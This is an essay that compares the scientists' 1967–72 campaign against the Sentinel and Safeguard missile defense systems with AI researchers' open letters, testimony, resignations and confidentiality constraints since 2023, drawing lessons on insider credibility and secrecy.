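# The antiballistic missile campaign as a model for AI researchers' public advocacy

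## The missile defense campaign and the AI advocacy compared with it

In the antiballistic missile campaign of 1967 to 1972, American scientists tried to stop the United States from building a defense against nuclear missiles. Some had advised presidents on weapons, and they argued against the system in magazines and before Congress. Others worked at universities and laboratories near the planned missile sites and helped residents organize. The government's final plan had twelve sites. It finished only one, in North Dakota, and Congress voted to shut it almost as soon as it was running (Spinardi, *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*, 2010).

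Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have run public campaigns since 2023, and the missile defense campaign is an obvious one for them to study because technical experts opposed a large weapons program and mostly got their way. But the government was the only buyer of missile defenses, and Congress funded them. Private companies build the most capable AI systems, largely with private money, and employ most of the people who understand those systems best. It is an open question which of the scientists' methods still work under these conditions.

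### What an antiballistic missile system was for

An antiballistic missile (ABM) is a missile meant to destroy incoming nuclear warheads before they reach their targets. The American design of the 1960s used two kinds, both armed with nuclear warheads. Spartan had a range of about 400 miles and would intercept above the atmosphere. Sprint, a short-range missile with very high acceleration, would intercept any warheads that got past Spartan. It could wait until they had entered the atmosphere and, Spinardi explains, drag had stripped away the lightweight decoys around them. Time's *An ABM Primer*, a guide for lay readers from the summer of 1969, describes two types of radar, one to detect the attack at long range and work out its path, and another to direct the interceptors.

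Many scientists who studied the design thought an attacker could beat it cheaply. *Advising or Legitimizing*, an account of how officials used scientific advice in the dispute, sorts their objections into technical and strategic ones. One technical weakness was the radars, which a nuclear explosion outside the atmosphere could blind for tens of seconds while more missiles came in behind it. An attacker could also send decoys and metal chaff so that the defender wasted interceptors on them. The system needed more complicated electronics than anyone had ever built, and nobody could test it under conditions resembling a nuclear attack. Jerome Wiesner, John Kennedy's former science adviser, added that defenders had to prepare for weapons whose designs they could only guess.

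The strategic objection rested on deterrence, the idea that neither superpower would attack as long as the other could still destroy it in return. If one side built a defense that seemed able to weaken that retaliation, the other would add enough warheads to overcome the defense. The United States had already reacted this way. The Soviet Union had put fewer than a hundred interceptors around Moscow, and *Stopping Sentinel*, a history of the scientists' part in the campaign, says this gave the Pentagon an excuse to develop thousands of separately aimed warheads for American missiles.

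The system had capable defenders. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the University of Chicago, complained that its critics imagined "rather backward Russians and very advanced Chinese". He said they assumed that the Soviets could not soon do what American engineers already knew how to do, and that the Chinese would quickly master decoys that had taken the United States a dozen years to develop. Not every opponent thought interception was impossible. According to Time, Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics and perhaps the best known opponent, believed that the 1969 version of the system was sound in principle but that the country did not yet need it.

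### From Sentinel to the 1972 treaty

Scientists argued against ABMs inside the government for a decade before they took the argument outside. In late 1957, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, President Eisenhower set up the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), a panel of outside scientists that advised the White House in confidence. After consulting it, he turned down the Army's first proposal to deploy a system. Kennedy's science advisers later persuaded him to hold off as well. By 1967 Lyndon Johnson was under pressure to deploy from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Congress and Republicans who meant to use the issue against him in the next election. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, opposed deployment and invited everyone who had served as presidential science adviser or as the Pentagon's director of research to give their views. All of them except John Foster, the serving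 research director, advised Johnson against deployment, but he went ahead with it.

McNamara announced the decision on September 18, 1967. The system, soon named Sentinel, was officially a light defense of the United States against China, which American planners thought might have a few long-range missiles by the mid-1970s. McNamara said it could also stop a missile launched by accident and add some protection for the Minuteman missiles, the main land-based part of the American nuclear force. He spent most of the speech explaining why a heavier defense against the Soviet Union would be futile. Baucom records in *Origins of the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1989) that two decades later McNamara stood by the first eighty percent of the speech but wished he could scrap the part about China.

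None of the three purposes required missiles near cities, because a Spartan could protect a city from far away. Yet when the Army named the first ten areas it would survey for sites, in November 1967, eight were near major cities. *Stopping Sentinel* concludes that the only rationale was to keep open the option of a massive defense of the population against Soviet missiles, a defense McNamara had just ruled out. From late 1968, residents around Seattle, Chicago, Boston and other cities protested against having nuclear warheads nearby.

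Richard Nixon took office in January 1969. On February 6 his defense secretary, Melvin Laird, halted Sentinel for a review. The national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, described the aim as to "pull the teeth of public criticism". On March 14 Nixon announced the replacement, Safeguard, which would have up to twelve sites away from the cities, with the first two beside Minuteman fields in Montana and North Dakota. Its chief purpose was to protect those missiles from a Soviet surprise attack, and its secondary purpose was to defend the population against China or an accidental launch. Safeguard used the same Spartan and Sprint interceptors as Sentinel, and Spinardi calls the technical difference between the two systems slight. Safeguard's supporters disagreed about what it was for. Kissinger told Nixon that some wanted only to protect the missile force, while others saw a first step toward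 shielding the cities from the Soviet Union.

The new sites addressed the neighbors' complaint but not the scientists' objections. Within a week the Federation of American Scientists (1969), a lobbying and education group founded after the Second World War, announced its opposition to Nixon's plan as well as Johnson's. The national debate then turned to whether the system would work and whether anyone needed it. On August 6, 1969, Safeguard survived a 50-50 Senate vote only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in its favor. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting each country to two ABM sites.

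### The advisers and the local scientists

Two groups of scientists campaigned against the ABM. The first was made up of nationally known advisers. Bethe had advised the government on strategic weapons since the Second World War, and in March 1968 he and Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, made the case against the ABM in *Scientific American*. By the time of the Senate fight, according to Spinardi, the opponents included every former presidential science adviser, some members of PSAC, and Herbert York, the Pentagon's first director of research. Many of them had already made the same case in private, with access to the secret studies, but without success.

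The other group had no official standing on weapons policy. Newell Mack, who tracked down the Army's proposed sites by writing to local newspapers and city officials, was a graduate student in biophysics in Seattle. Near Chicago, the leading figures were a handful of physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, a government center for nonmilitary nuclear research. They had met over lunch for years to discuss arms control, and they spoke as private citizens. After one of them read in his community newspaper that the missiles were coming, the group spent two weeks reading the published literature and congressional hearings, and telephoned the Army's Sentinel command with questions, before approaching the press. These scientists knew enough physics to follow the argument and notice when an official's answer was unsound, and they were neighbors of the people they were talking to.

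The two groups relied on each other. Bethe spoke to scientists in Seattle in July 1967, before the Sentinel program existed, and his article with Garwin became basic reading for local organizers. The local fights turned a dispute among specialists into a national issue, and *Stopping Sentinel* credits them with convincing politicians that Congress should decide the matter for itself. But the two groups' aims differed somewhat. The Argonne physicists agreed that nobody had a good reason to put nuclear warheads inside a metropolitan area, but some of them had no objection to a light missile defense.

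Physicists were divided over Safeguard, and most Americans took no part in the debate. Edward Teller, often called the father of the hydrogen bomb, and the Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner both testified for the system. Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, helped found a committee in its favor and later bragged that with four young analysts and $15,000 he had outdone an opposition with millions of dollars. On public opinion, Baucom cites a July 1969 Gallup poll in which 58 percent had no opinion on deployment or did not know enough to have one, and a survey from four years earlier in which two out of three believed the country already had a missile defense.

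### What AI researchers have done since 2023

Much of the AI researchers' advocacy concerns frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose models. The advocacy has taken four main forms.

Researchers have signed open letters. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Researchers have also testified to legislatures. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told senators that he had left OpenAI partly to speak more freely, and *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) covered a New York City Council hearing with former AI company researchers five days later. Some researchers have resigned publicly, including one at Anthropic who warned in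 September 2026 that AI companies were gambling with people's lives (Fortune, 2026). Employees have also pressed their own companies to change course. According to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), 573 Google employees and 93 OpenAI employees called on their leaders to decline requests from the Pentagon.

The July letter differs from the ABM campaign in two ways. Its signatories include the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, whereas the generals who wanted Sentinel did not sign petitions against it. The AI employees also want the government to start something new, using tools that they say do not exist yet, while the ABM's opponents only wanted it not to build a system, and one more Senate vote might have been enough.

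### How to tell whether a tactic transfers

In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser start from the premise that no earlier episode matches AI closely enough to serve as a recipe. They discuss the governance of nuclear weapons in the 1940s and 1950s, genetic engineering in the 1970s, and the polygraph and other forensic tools, which they consider imperfect analogies that together help to show the realistic options. In *We've Been Here Before*, the longer version of the essay, they complain that people too often reach for a single precedent, usually the wartime atomic bomb project or the 1975 meeting at Asilomar where biologists drew up limits for their own work. They add that the differences between a precedent and AI can be as useful as the similarities.

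Anyone who reasons from missile defense alone is open to that complaint. One way to answer it is to compare the cases tactic by tactic, so that if the comparison fails for one tactic, it can still hold for others. A tactic transfers if the conditions that made it work in the ABM campaign also hold for AI, so the comparison has to identify how each tactic worked and which conditions it depended on.

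Two of Aidinoff and Kaiser's examples show how much the results of voluntary restraint among researchers depend on the conditions. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked his colleagues to stop publishing results on nuclear fission. In the mid-1970s the biologist Paul Berg and others asked theirs to pause certain experiments that combined genetic material from different organisms. Szilard could not enforce his request, and some physicists refused. Still, enough papers disappeared from the *Physical Review* for Soviet physicists to notice, and they took the silence as confirmation that fission could make a weapon. Berg's request won wide support, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines for its grantees that drew on the biologists' recommendations. Aidinoff and Kaiser do not discuss the contrast in terms of money, but money seems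 to matter a good deal here, because a company with private capital can do without public grants and so avoid the conditions attached to them.

Even in the biologists' case, people outside the field helped set the rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, held months of public meetings and in 1977 adopted stricter rules than the federal ones, with a local biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that self-policing by researchers is never enough, that oversight must include people outside the field, and that reviews must be repeated as the technology changes. The engineers who put Sentinel sites next to suburbs misjudged the public's reaction, and Aidinoff and Kaiser hold that scientists have a poor record of predicting how the public and politicians will receive their inventions.

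The polygraph is the most discouraging precedent for experts who hope to win by being right. According to the essay in Issues in Science and Technology, scientists' doubts helped keep the polygraph out of American courtrooms because a federal court had ruled in the 1920s that scientific evidence must rest on methods scientists generally accept. Employers were not bound by that rule and could ignore the same doubts. In 1983 a congressional research office estimated that organizations outside the federal government were giving more than a million polygraph tests a year for hiring purposes.

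A precedent is also of little use if the tactic did not cause the result. The ABM program had problems besides the scientists' opposition. Baucom describes how the Army, once its main sponsor, lost much of its enthusiasm as it became absorbed in the Vietnam War, and Spinardi finds Safeguard's approval more puzzling than its demise. Showing how a tactic worked therefore requires some evidence that it changed what a particular person or body did, such as a senator who dropped his support or an Army command that moved a site.

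## Insider standing: government advisers and departing AI researchers

The best-known critics of the ABM had spent years making nuclear weapons. Bethe led the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos, where the United States designed its first atomic bombs, from 1943 to 1945. Garwin (2006) recalled in *The Secret Hans* that in 1951 Bethe helped determine whether a hydrogen bomb was possible, despite his doubts about it. Garwin, then a young assistant professor, was also at Los Alamos that summer. He designed the experimental hydrogen device that the United States set off on a Pacific atoll, according to Physics Today's *Remembering Richard Garwin, physicist and science adviser*.

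Both men were insiders, people who know a technology from working on it or officially advising on it, whether or not they still do. Insiders can speak confidently about things others only suspect, and audiences tend to believe them. How much they deserve that trust depends partly on what they stand to gain and how long ago they learned what they know.

### Ten years of White House advice

The physicists who had led the wartime work on radar and the bomb stayed on as advisers to the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. *Advising or Legitimizing* describes how the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), which Eisenhower formed from an existing committee, brought them closer to the White House. Its chairman, MIT president James Killian, also became the full-time White House science adviser. On the scientists' advice, Eisenhower created a civilian post to supervise all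 the armed forces' research. He gave it to Herbert York, a PSAC member who had run the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory.

Their influence went well beyond missile defense. In 1958 Bethe chaired a panel on how to detect nuclear tests, and PSAC then advised Eisenhower to go ahead with an international conference of experts, which met in Geneva that summer, according to the Forum on Physics & Society, a physicists' newsletter. Bridger writes in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* that many elite physicists used their access to win government money for science and to press for arms control, an effort that led to the partial test ban treaty of 1963.

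Scientific advisers privately persuaded presidents against deploying an ABM several times. They persuaded even Kennedy, who had attacked Eisenhower during the 1960 campaign for failing to deploy one. *Stopping Sentinel* credits scientific advisers and others in the executive branch with stopping Nike-Zeus and Nike-X, the two main systems proposed between Sputnik and Sentinel. But the advisers' influence depended on fear of the Soviet Union's technical lead. Once the United States was obviously ahead in missiles and in space, the public lost interest and presidents needed the scientists less.

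### The 1967 meeting with Johnson

The seven men McNamara brought to the president in 1967 had between them held the government's two top technical posts since Sputnik. Killian, George Kistiakowsky, Jerome Wiesner and Donald Hornig had been science advisers to Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson. York, Harold Brown and John Foster had directed the Pentagon's research. Foster, the lone dissenter, was the only one then responsible for developing the system. Hornig agreed with the majority while still working for Johnson, so holding office did not by itself decide what a man recommended.

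Johnson was unlikely to be persuaded against deploying an ABM. As a senator in 1958, he had led an investigation of the American response to Sputnik and had particularly criticized Eisenhower's refusal to develop an ABM. He did side with McNamara against deployment in late 1965, apparently because a $20 billion program would have strained a budget already paying for Vietnam and his domestic programs. But on September 14, 1967, Nixon warned that if Johnson did not deploy, the Republicans would turn the "missile gap" charge, which Kennedy had used against them in 1960, back on the Democrats. McNamara announced Sentinel four days later. Von Hippel (2024), in *Not just Oppenheimer*, also attributes the decision to pressure from Nixon. This pressure did not answer the advisers' technical objections, and no further argument about radars or decoys would have relieved it.

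In the speech announcing Sentinel, McNamara then named all seven and said they had recommended against defending the population from a Soviet attack. He left out that six of them had also opposed the light defense against China that he was announcing. A listener could easily have concluded that the country's leading weapons scientists approved of it.

### Why some of the advisers went public

When the advisers lost what *Advising or Legitimizing* calls "primarily a battle for the President's mind", a few of them, notably Bethe, Wiesner and York, took the case to Congress and the public. Bethe justified this on the principle that scientists owed the state their service but also owed the public an account of policy, especially when it had become unwise or dangerous. *Hans Bethe, Nuclear Model* (2018), a conference abstract from Harvard, describes this view, then questions how well he lived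 up to it.

They could also afford to speak, because their advisory work was part-time and an angry president could take away their access but not their salaries. Bethe was a professor at Cornell, Wiesner was at MIT and York was at the University of California. Garwin worked for IBM, which had many customers besides the government. His candor still had consequences for him and his fellow advisers. Nixon disbanded PSAC in 1973, and von Hippel, in Peace Magazine's *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025*, thinks Garwin's public criticism was probably a large part of the reason. Garwin had attacked both Safeguard and the administration's plan for a supersonic airliner.

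This security let the advisers break with the administration over one program without giving up their profession, though it did not make them disinterested, since some had financial ties to the weapons business. Researchers who train frontier AI models seldom have that option. Few universities can pay for the computing power the work requires, so researchers who leave their company usually have to give up the work as well.

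### Hinton, Coxon, Hubinger and Robinson

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI systems, was in a position more like Bethe's when he left Google in May 2023. He was 75 and had spent much of his career at universities. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, and that Google had acted responsibly. His standing came from decades of published work and depended little on whether he knew the company's current plans.

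Jacob Coxon had no such reputation when he announced his resignation on X on September 8, 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses human abilities and keeps improving itself (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He said he was leaving the industry.

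Coxon said the companies' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

The post drew a lot of attention for a junior researcher's resignation. Within three days Coxon gave an extended interview to CBS News, which ran *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), and he later testified before the New York City Council. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, reported in its September newsletter, *AISN #81*, that public attention to AI risk had surged.

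Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, did not resign, but he replied the next day that Coxon was correct. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, he judged current models to be low-risk.

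In 1967 the official responsible for the technology disagreed with its critics, whereas in Coxon's case the manager responsible for the safety research agreed with him in public and kept his job. That agreement makes Coxon's warning more credible, but it also puts less pressure on the company to answer it. The ABM's critics contradicted an official claim that the system would be useful, and when a former science adviser said it would not be, the government had to explain why he was wrong. A company whose own staff say openly that AI could kill everyone has no such claim to defend. It can agree about the danger and still hold that the world is better off with its models than with those of a less careful rival.

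By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned too, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when it needed to, according to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). Robinson's complaint matters more than a general expression of alarm because the public learns much of what it knows about a new model's dangers from reports like those he oversaw. But a complaint about culture is hard for outsiders to check, and by itself it is little evidence of whether any particular report was wrong.

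### Whether to leave or stay

On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The next day OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers. Bengio's advice contradicts a common view among safety researchers, that people who care about the risks do more good inside the companies, where they can test unreleased models and argue with the people who decide whether to release them. On that view, if they resign, someone less worried will take their place. Stanciuc interprets Hubinger's reply as a sign that he still finds this a good enough reason to stay, and Coxon's resignation as a sign that Coxon no longer does.

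The ABM advisers tried both staying inside and going public. Staying inside worked for most of a decade, and a public campaign would probably have added little while Eisenhower and Kennedy were listening. Inside advice stopped working when the president's reasons were no longer technical. During the Nixon administration's two-month review in early 1969, the Pentagon did not consult its own outside panel, the Defense Science Board, and it did not consult PSAC until three days after Nixon had announced Safeguard. Nearly all of PSAC's members thought the deployment senseless, and the administration asked them to keep that view private. It made an exception for Gordon MacDonald, who supported a limited deployment, and was happy for the Senate to hear his view.

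Officials kept citing scientists whose advice they had ignored. In 1970 Foster told senators that a committee including opponents of Safeguard had reported that the equipment would do the job the Pentagon wanted. Two committee members, Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, wrote that the committee had recommended no such thing. Their case can support either side of the present dispute. Serving on the committee allowed Foster to claim their support, but they could correct him with authority only because they had served.

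The most useful example for AI employees may be what the advisers did next, which was to stay involved until someone misrepresented them and then contradict him in public. Hubinger has shown that a person can speak bluntly at one frontier AI company without leaving. It is much less clear how safe this is for less senior people, or on subjects that embarrass an employer more. Someone who stays to have influence could at least decide in advance what would count as having lost it. Johnson's advisers got an unmistakable sign when he overruled them, but AI researchers may never get one, because a company makes many small decisions to continue and few of them look final.

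A single departure rarely stops a project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944 and was, by von Hippel's account, the only scientist to do so on moral grounds, but the project continued without him. His influence came later, as the first secretary general of the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met to discuss arms control. Participants discussed arguments like Bethe and Garwin's there in the mid-1960s, and von Hippel credits such discussions with helping to persuade Soviet leaders to accept the 1972 ABM Treaty. Resigning freed Rotblat for this work, which took decades. Employees who leave together might have more immediate leverage, depending on how hard they are to replace.

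### Insiders who misjudged a race

The argument for staying depends largely on the belief that a competitor will go faster. Insiders have been badly wrong about this before, partly because of their privileged position.

Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for years because he feared its use. But in August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge work on an atomic bomb, because German scientists had been the first to split a heavy nucleus and Szilard believed Hitler would get the bomb first. In June 1942, when the Manhattan Project had barely started, Germany decided against a full bomb program, chiefly because it would take too long and use too many scarce materials. By late 1944 American intelligence had concluded that there was no serious German effort. Rotblat's colleagues had joined to beat Hitler to the bomb, but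 almost all of them stayed to finish the project.

Daniel Ellsberg made a similar mistake with better access. In the late 1950s he was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, and he read secret forecasts that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. He and a colleague, both in their late twenties, declined RAND's generous pension because they did not expect to live long enough to collect it. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate found that the Soviets had four such missiles, while the United States had about forty. "My clearances had been my undoing," Ellsberg wrote in his memoir, *The Doomsday Machine* (2017). He had mistaken a false belief for privileged knowledge because it came from secret documents, and few people without a clearance could examine the evidence and object.

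During the ABM dispute, Pentagon leaks in 1966 and 1967 described a second, larger Soviet missile defense under construction across the path of American missiles. It turned out to be a system for shooting down aircraft.

The wartime comparison is weaker for competition between AI companies, which can buy and test each other's products and so do not need secret intelligence to know they have rivals. It is stronger where people justify speed by what a foreign government might be doing in secret. Insiders also sometimes underestimate their rivals. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, and it took four years. Szilard's fear was reasonable given what he knew in 1939. It is harder to excuse how few people reconsidered when the evidence changed. Someone who stays at an AI company because of a race should be able to say what evidence would persuade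 them that the race had ended, or that a rival would slow down too.

### Wilson's case against the advisers

Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard, has attacked the advisers' reputation for independence. In *Strange stability* (Wilson, 2025), he argues that the scientists who founded arms control were closely tied to weapons contractors and the military, and that these ties shaped their advice. They promoted "strategic stability", in which neither side would be tempted to strike first. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), Wilson said that strategists applied the idea flexibly, often to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. He says the scientists always wanted more research and development. They treated disarmament as utopian, which suited the institutions they represented.

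Hans Bethe is a central example of insider standing. According to *Hans Bethe, Nuclear Model*, he counseled restraint in public while working as a highly paid consultant to companies designing the ABM system, and he also worked on ways to defeat missile defenses. According to *Strange Stability* (2026), the draft that Bethe and Garwin first submitted for their *Scientific American* article supported the ABM system, and the magazine's editors steered them into opposing it.

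Wilson repeated the charge in January 2026 in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which then published replies from von Hippel, the security scholar Herbert Lin, Garwin's son Tom and the historian Barton Bernstein. Bernstein (2026), in *Responsibility in scholarship*, goes through Wilson's evidence document by document. Wilson cites a 1960 letter in which, he says, Bethe recommended spending $335 million on the ABM. Bernstein finds the letter ambiguous and thinks it may have endorsed a $63 million cut. Wilson also quotes a 1965 PSAC panel report that favored continued development, but he leaves out an early passage warning that deployment might be "to the long-term net disadvantage of the United States". Bernstein suspects that the panel was divided and offered the ABM's supporters some research money instead of the deployment they wanted.

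Bernstein's best evidence is a three-page letter against Safeguard that Garwin sent every senator in July 1969. In it Garwin wrote, "I have contributed to the development of the concepts used in Safeguard," which makes it hard to argue that he hid this work. Bernstein also doubts that Garwin consulted for any outside defense contractor after about 1952. He does not deny that Bethe was a paid consultant, but he asks why Wilson assumes that the consulting, rather than honest analysis, explains Bethe's shifting positions. Outsiders cannot settle this at present because the government has closed Bethe's papers to researchers.

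Some of the quarrel may come from assuming that the two physicists opposed all missile defense. Bernstein points out that they wrote of reducing an ABM's effectiveness, while the magazine claimed they had shown how to "nullify" it, and that their wording left room for a light system. In his letter to the senators, Garwin also left open a different defense for the missile bases. This fits both Wilson's description of men who wanted research to continue and Bernstein's description, since a scientist can sincerely think one system foolish and another worth studying.

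If Wilson is right about the money, Bethe could still have been right about the radars. A contractor's consultant who argues against deployment is arguing against his client's largest possible order, although a long research program would still pay him. But the money would make Bethe's name a weaker reason to believe his claims. In 1969 Senator William Fulbright challenged Laird to name outside scientists who supported the ABM and were neither contractors nor employed by the Pentagon. By the abstract's account, Bethe would have failed the same test as an opponent of the ABM.

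### Shares and aging knowledge

J. Nathan Matias, who studies technology policy, applied Wilson's book to AI in August 2026. He advises asking how insiders who present themselves as truth-tellers got their position and who benefits from what they say. He also warns that companies can steer a debate by defining its terms, and suggests that "safety" and "alignment" may now serve the purpose that "stability" once did. He wonders whether well-funded figures who describe an AI apocalypse are trying to build something like the military-industrial complex, with secure jobs for themselves. Wilson himself told the Harvard Gazette that he had only a hunch that Silicon Valley now supplies some of the most influential experts of this kind.

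Matias's suspicion applies most to executives and researchers who warn about a product while being paid to build it, and much less to Coxon, who said he was leaving the industry. Matias admits that he has an interest too, because he wants governments, universities and auditing firms to pay for stable jobs evaluating AI, which is work he does. His interest is no reason to ignore him, but it shows that excluding everyone with a stake would leave very few experts.

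AI companies often pay researchers partly in shares, so a former employee may still have a financial interest in the company. A shareholder's call for strict regulation could serve their own interest even though it seems to go against it. Rules that burden smaller rivals could raise the shares' value, and a warning that the company's technology could overpower humanity also advertises how powerful it is. Listeners need to know what the speaker owns to work out which way the bias runs. In his letter, Garwin told the senators about his part in the system before he criticized it. A departing AI researcher could do the same and also disclose any shares, consulting income or new employer with an interest in the outcome.

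Insider authority also fades with time, and much faster in AI. York had left the Pentagon in 1961, yet he could still judge Safeguard eight years later because the physics of interception had not changed and the design had changed slowly. Garwin kept his access to classified information. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Memories of Dick Garwin*, a former colleague recalls that having him as a co-author protected the group's calculations from the usual objection that outsiders had not seen the classified data.

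AI companies replace their leading models within months, and researchers lose access to unreleased ones on the day they leave. What Coxon knew about Anthropic's training methods in September 2026 may be of little use a year later. His main claims should last longer, because they concern competition between companies and the companies' reasons for carrying on. Hinton's general arguments about the technology depend even less on current access. But a company can answer criticism of its conduct by saying that it has since improved, as OpenAI did in reply to Robinson. A former employee cannot check this without help from someone who still works there.

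## Confidential information: state secrets and company secrets

Bethe and Garwin knew classified facts about the weapons they criticized, and could have gone to prison for revealing them without permission. AI researchers who describe their employer's unpublished work usually risk their job, a lawsuit and sometimes their shares. Secrecy still hindered the ABM's critics less than it hinders people at AI companies, even though the critics faced harsher penalties. They could make most of their case from published facts, and could ask for permission when they wanted to use more.

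### How critics argued about a classified weapon

In June 1967 Bethe gave a talk at the University of Wisconsin on how difficult missile defense is. After the Sentinel decision that September, he reworked it and asked the Defense Department to let him include material that had been classified, and the department agreed. He gave the new version in December at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, where Garwin added further objections. Gerard Piel, the publisher of *Scientific American*, was in the audience and urged them to write it up. According to *Stopping Sentinel*, that is how their March 1968 article came about.

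The Defense Department cleared evidence that Bethe then used against its program. McNamara, who was still secretary, had just argued publicly against a heavy missile defense, which may have helped. The procedure also mattered, because an official who reviews a text for secrets is supposed to ask what a foreign enemy could learn from it, not whether it embarrasses the department. Once Bethe had permission, nobody could accuse him of leaking.

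In Seattle, the Army's public relations staff disputed the scientists' arguments against the planned base. Senator Henry Jackson, for years one of the ABM's staunchest supporters, arranged a classified briefing for Edward Stern, a University of Washington physicist who happened to have a security clearance. Stern told his colleagues afterward that he could not give details but that their arguments were right.

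By itself this was thin evidence, because nobody else could check it and Stern was not neutral, having written one of the group's reports on the ABM. It was useful because the group had already explained its reasoning publicly, and Stern only had to say whether anything in the secret material contradicted it.

The Argonne physicists near Chicago made their case without a briefing. At an Army session for local officials, someone asked how far from the city the missiles could be placed without becoming less effective. Colonel William Wray, who ran site operations for Sentinel, declined to answer "for security reasons". The physicists then pointed out to reporters that anyone could work out the answer from the Spartan missile's well-publicized range. The Army also refused to send a speaker to a village meeting in Westchester because information about the sites was classified, so the nearly 400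 residents who came heard from two Argonne physicists instead.

*Advice and Dissent* (2019) concludes from the dispute that the public can debate an advanced weapon's general capabilities without learning the classified details of its hardware or tactics. That was true of the ABM partly because the main objections rested on physics, and partly because the Pentagon had to describe the system to Congress to get money for it, and the Argonne physicists could read the hearings. A company that raises private money can describe its plans only to investors.

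### The advisers who kept quiet

Serving presidential advisers accepted a restriction that went well beyond keeping classified facts secret. In *Presidential Advisors*, a 1971 Harvard Crimson interview, Wiesner said that as Kennedy's science adviser he had been an assistant to the president, not a representative of the scientific community. He could not oppose the president in that job and did not intend to. He thought part-time members of PSAC or a Pentagon committee had much less of an obligation. Kistiakowsky recalled in the same interview that PSAC had fought similar battles over military proposals in its first years, but "completely in camera", between the White House office and the Pentagon.

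In 1969 the part-time members kept quiet too. The Nixon administration asked PSAC's members not to reveal their opposition to Safeguard because it wanted to protect the impression that the president's own experts might agree with him. It was not protecting technical secrets, since former advisers had been making the same objections to the Senate that March. The administration made an exception for Gordon MacDonald but gained little from it. After he testified, Senator Albert Gore told him that his conclusion was very similar to that of Hornig, who had just testified against deployment.

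The members had no strong legal reason to comply, so something else must explain their silence. *Advice and Dissent* suggests that scientists had hardly discussed among themselves what an adviser owes the public. New advisers faced the question unprepared and under pressure, and rather uncritically adopted the confidentiality and team spirit of the officials around them. Something similar could easily happen at an AI company, where a new researcher learns from colleagues what people there do and do not talk about.

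### What an AI employee signs

Employees of AI companies normally sign a confidentiality agreement when they join, and the company can sue them if they break it. The law separately protects trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A company's training methods can easily qualify, and so can evidence that the training has gone wrong. Most American employees also work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid.

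OpenAI could also use shares to pressure former employees. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares he had earned by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had offered him little protection, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

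A promise not to disparage a company covers far more than secrets. A former employee who has made one cannot safely criticize the company, even on the basis of its own press releases. Classification rules stopped Bethe from revealing certain facts, but he was always free to call the ABM a mistake.

In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking up about the risks they saw. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. According to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, the letter called on companies to adopt four principles. The first three were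 to end agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and to build a culture that tolerates open criticism. The fourth was not to punish anyone who revealed confidential information about risks to the public after other channels had failed.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the signatories accused the company of recklessness but gave few details. The complaint is fair from a reader's point of view, although the signatories could reply that the agreements prevented them from giving more. Stern, who was similarly constrained, could vouch for an argument that other people had already published, but the signatories had no detailed public account of OpenAI's conduct to confirm.

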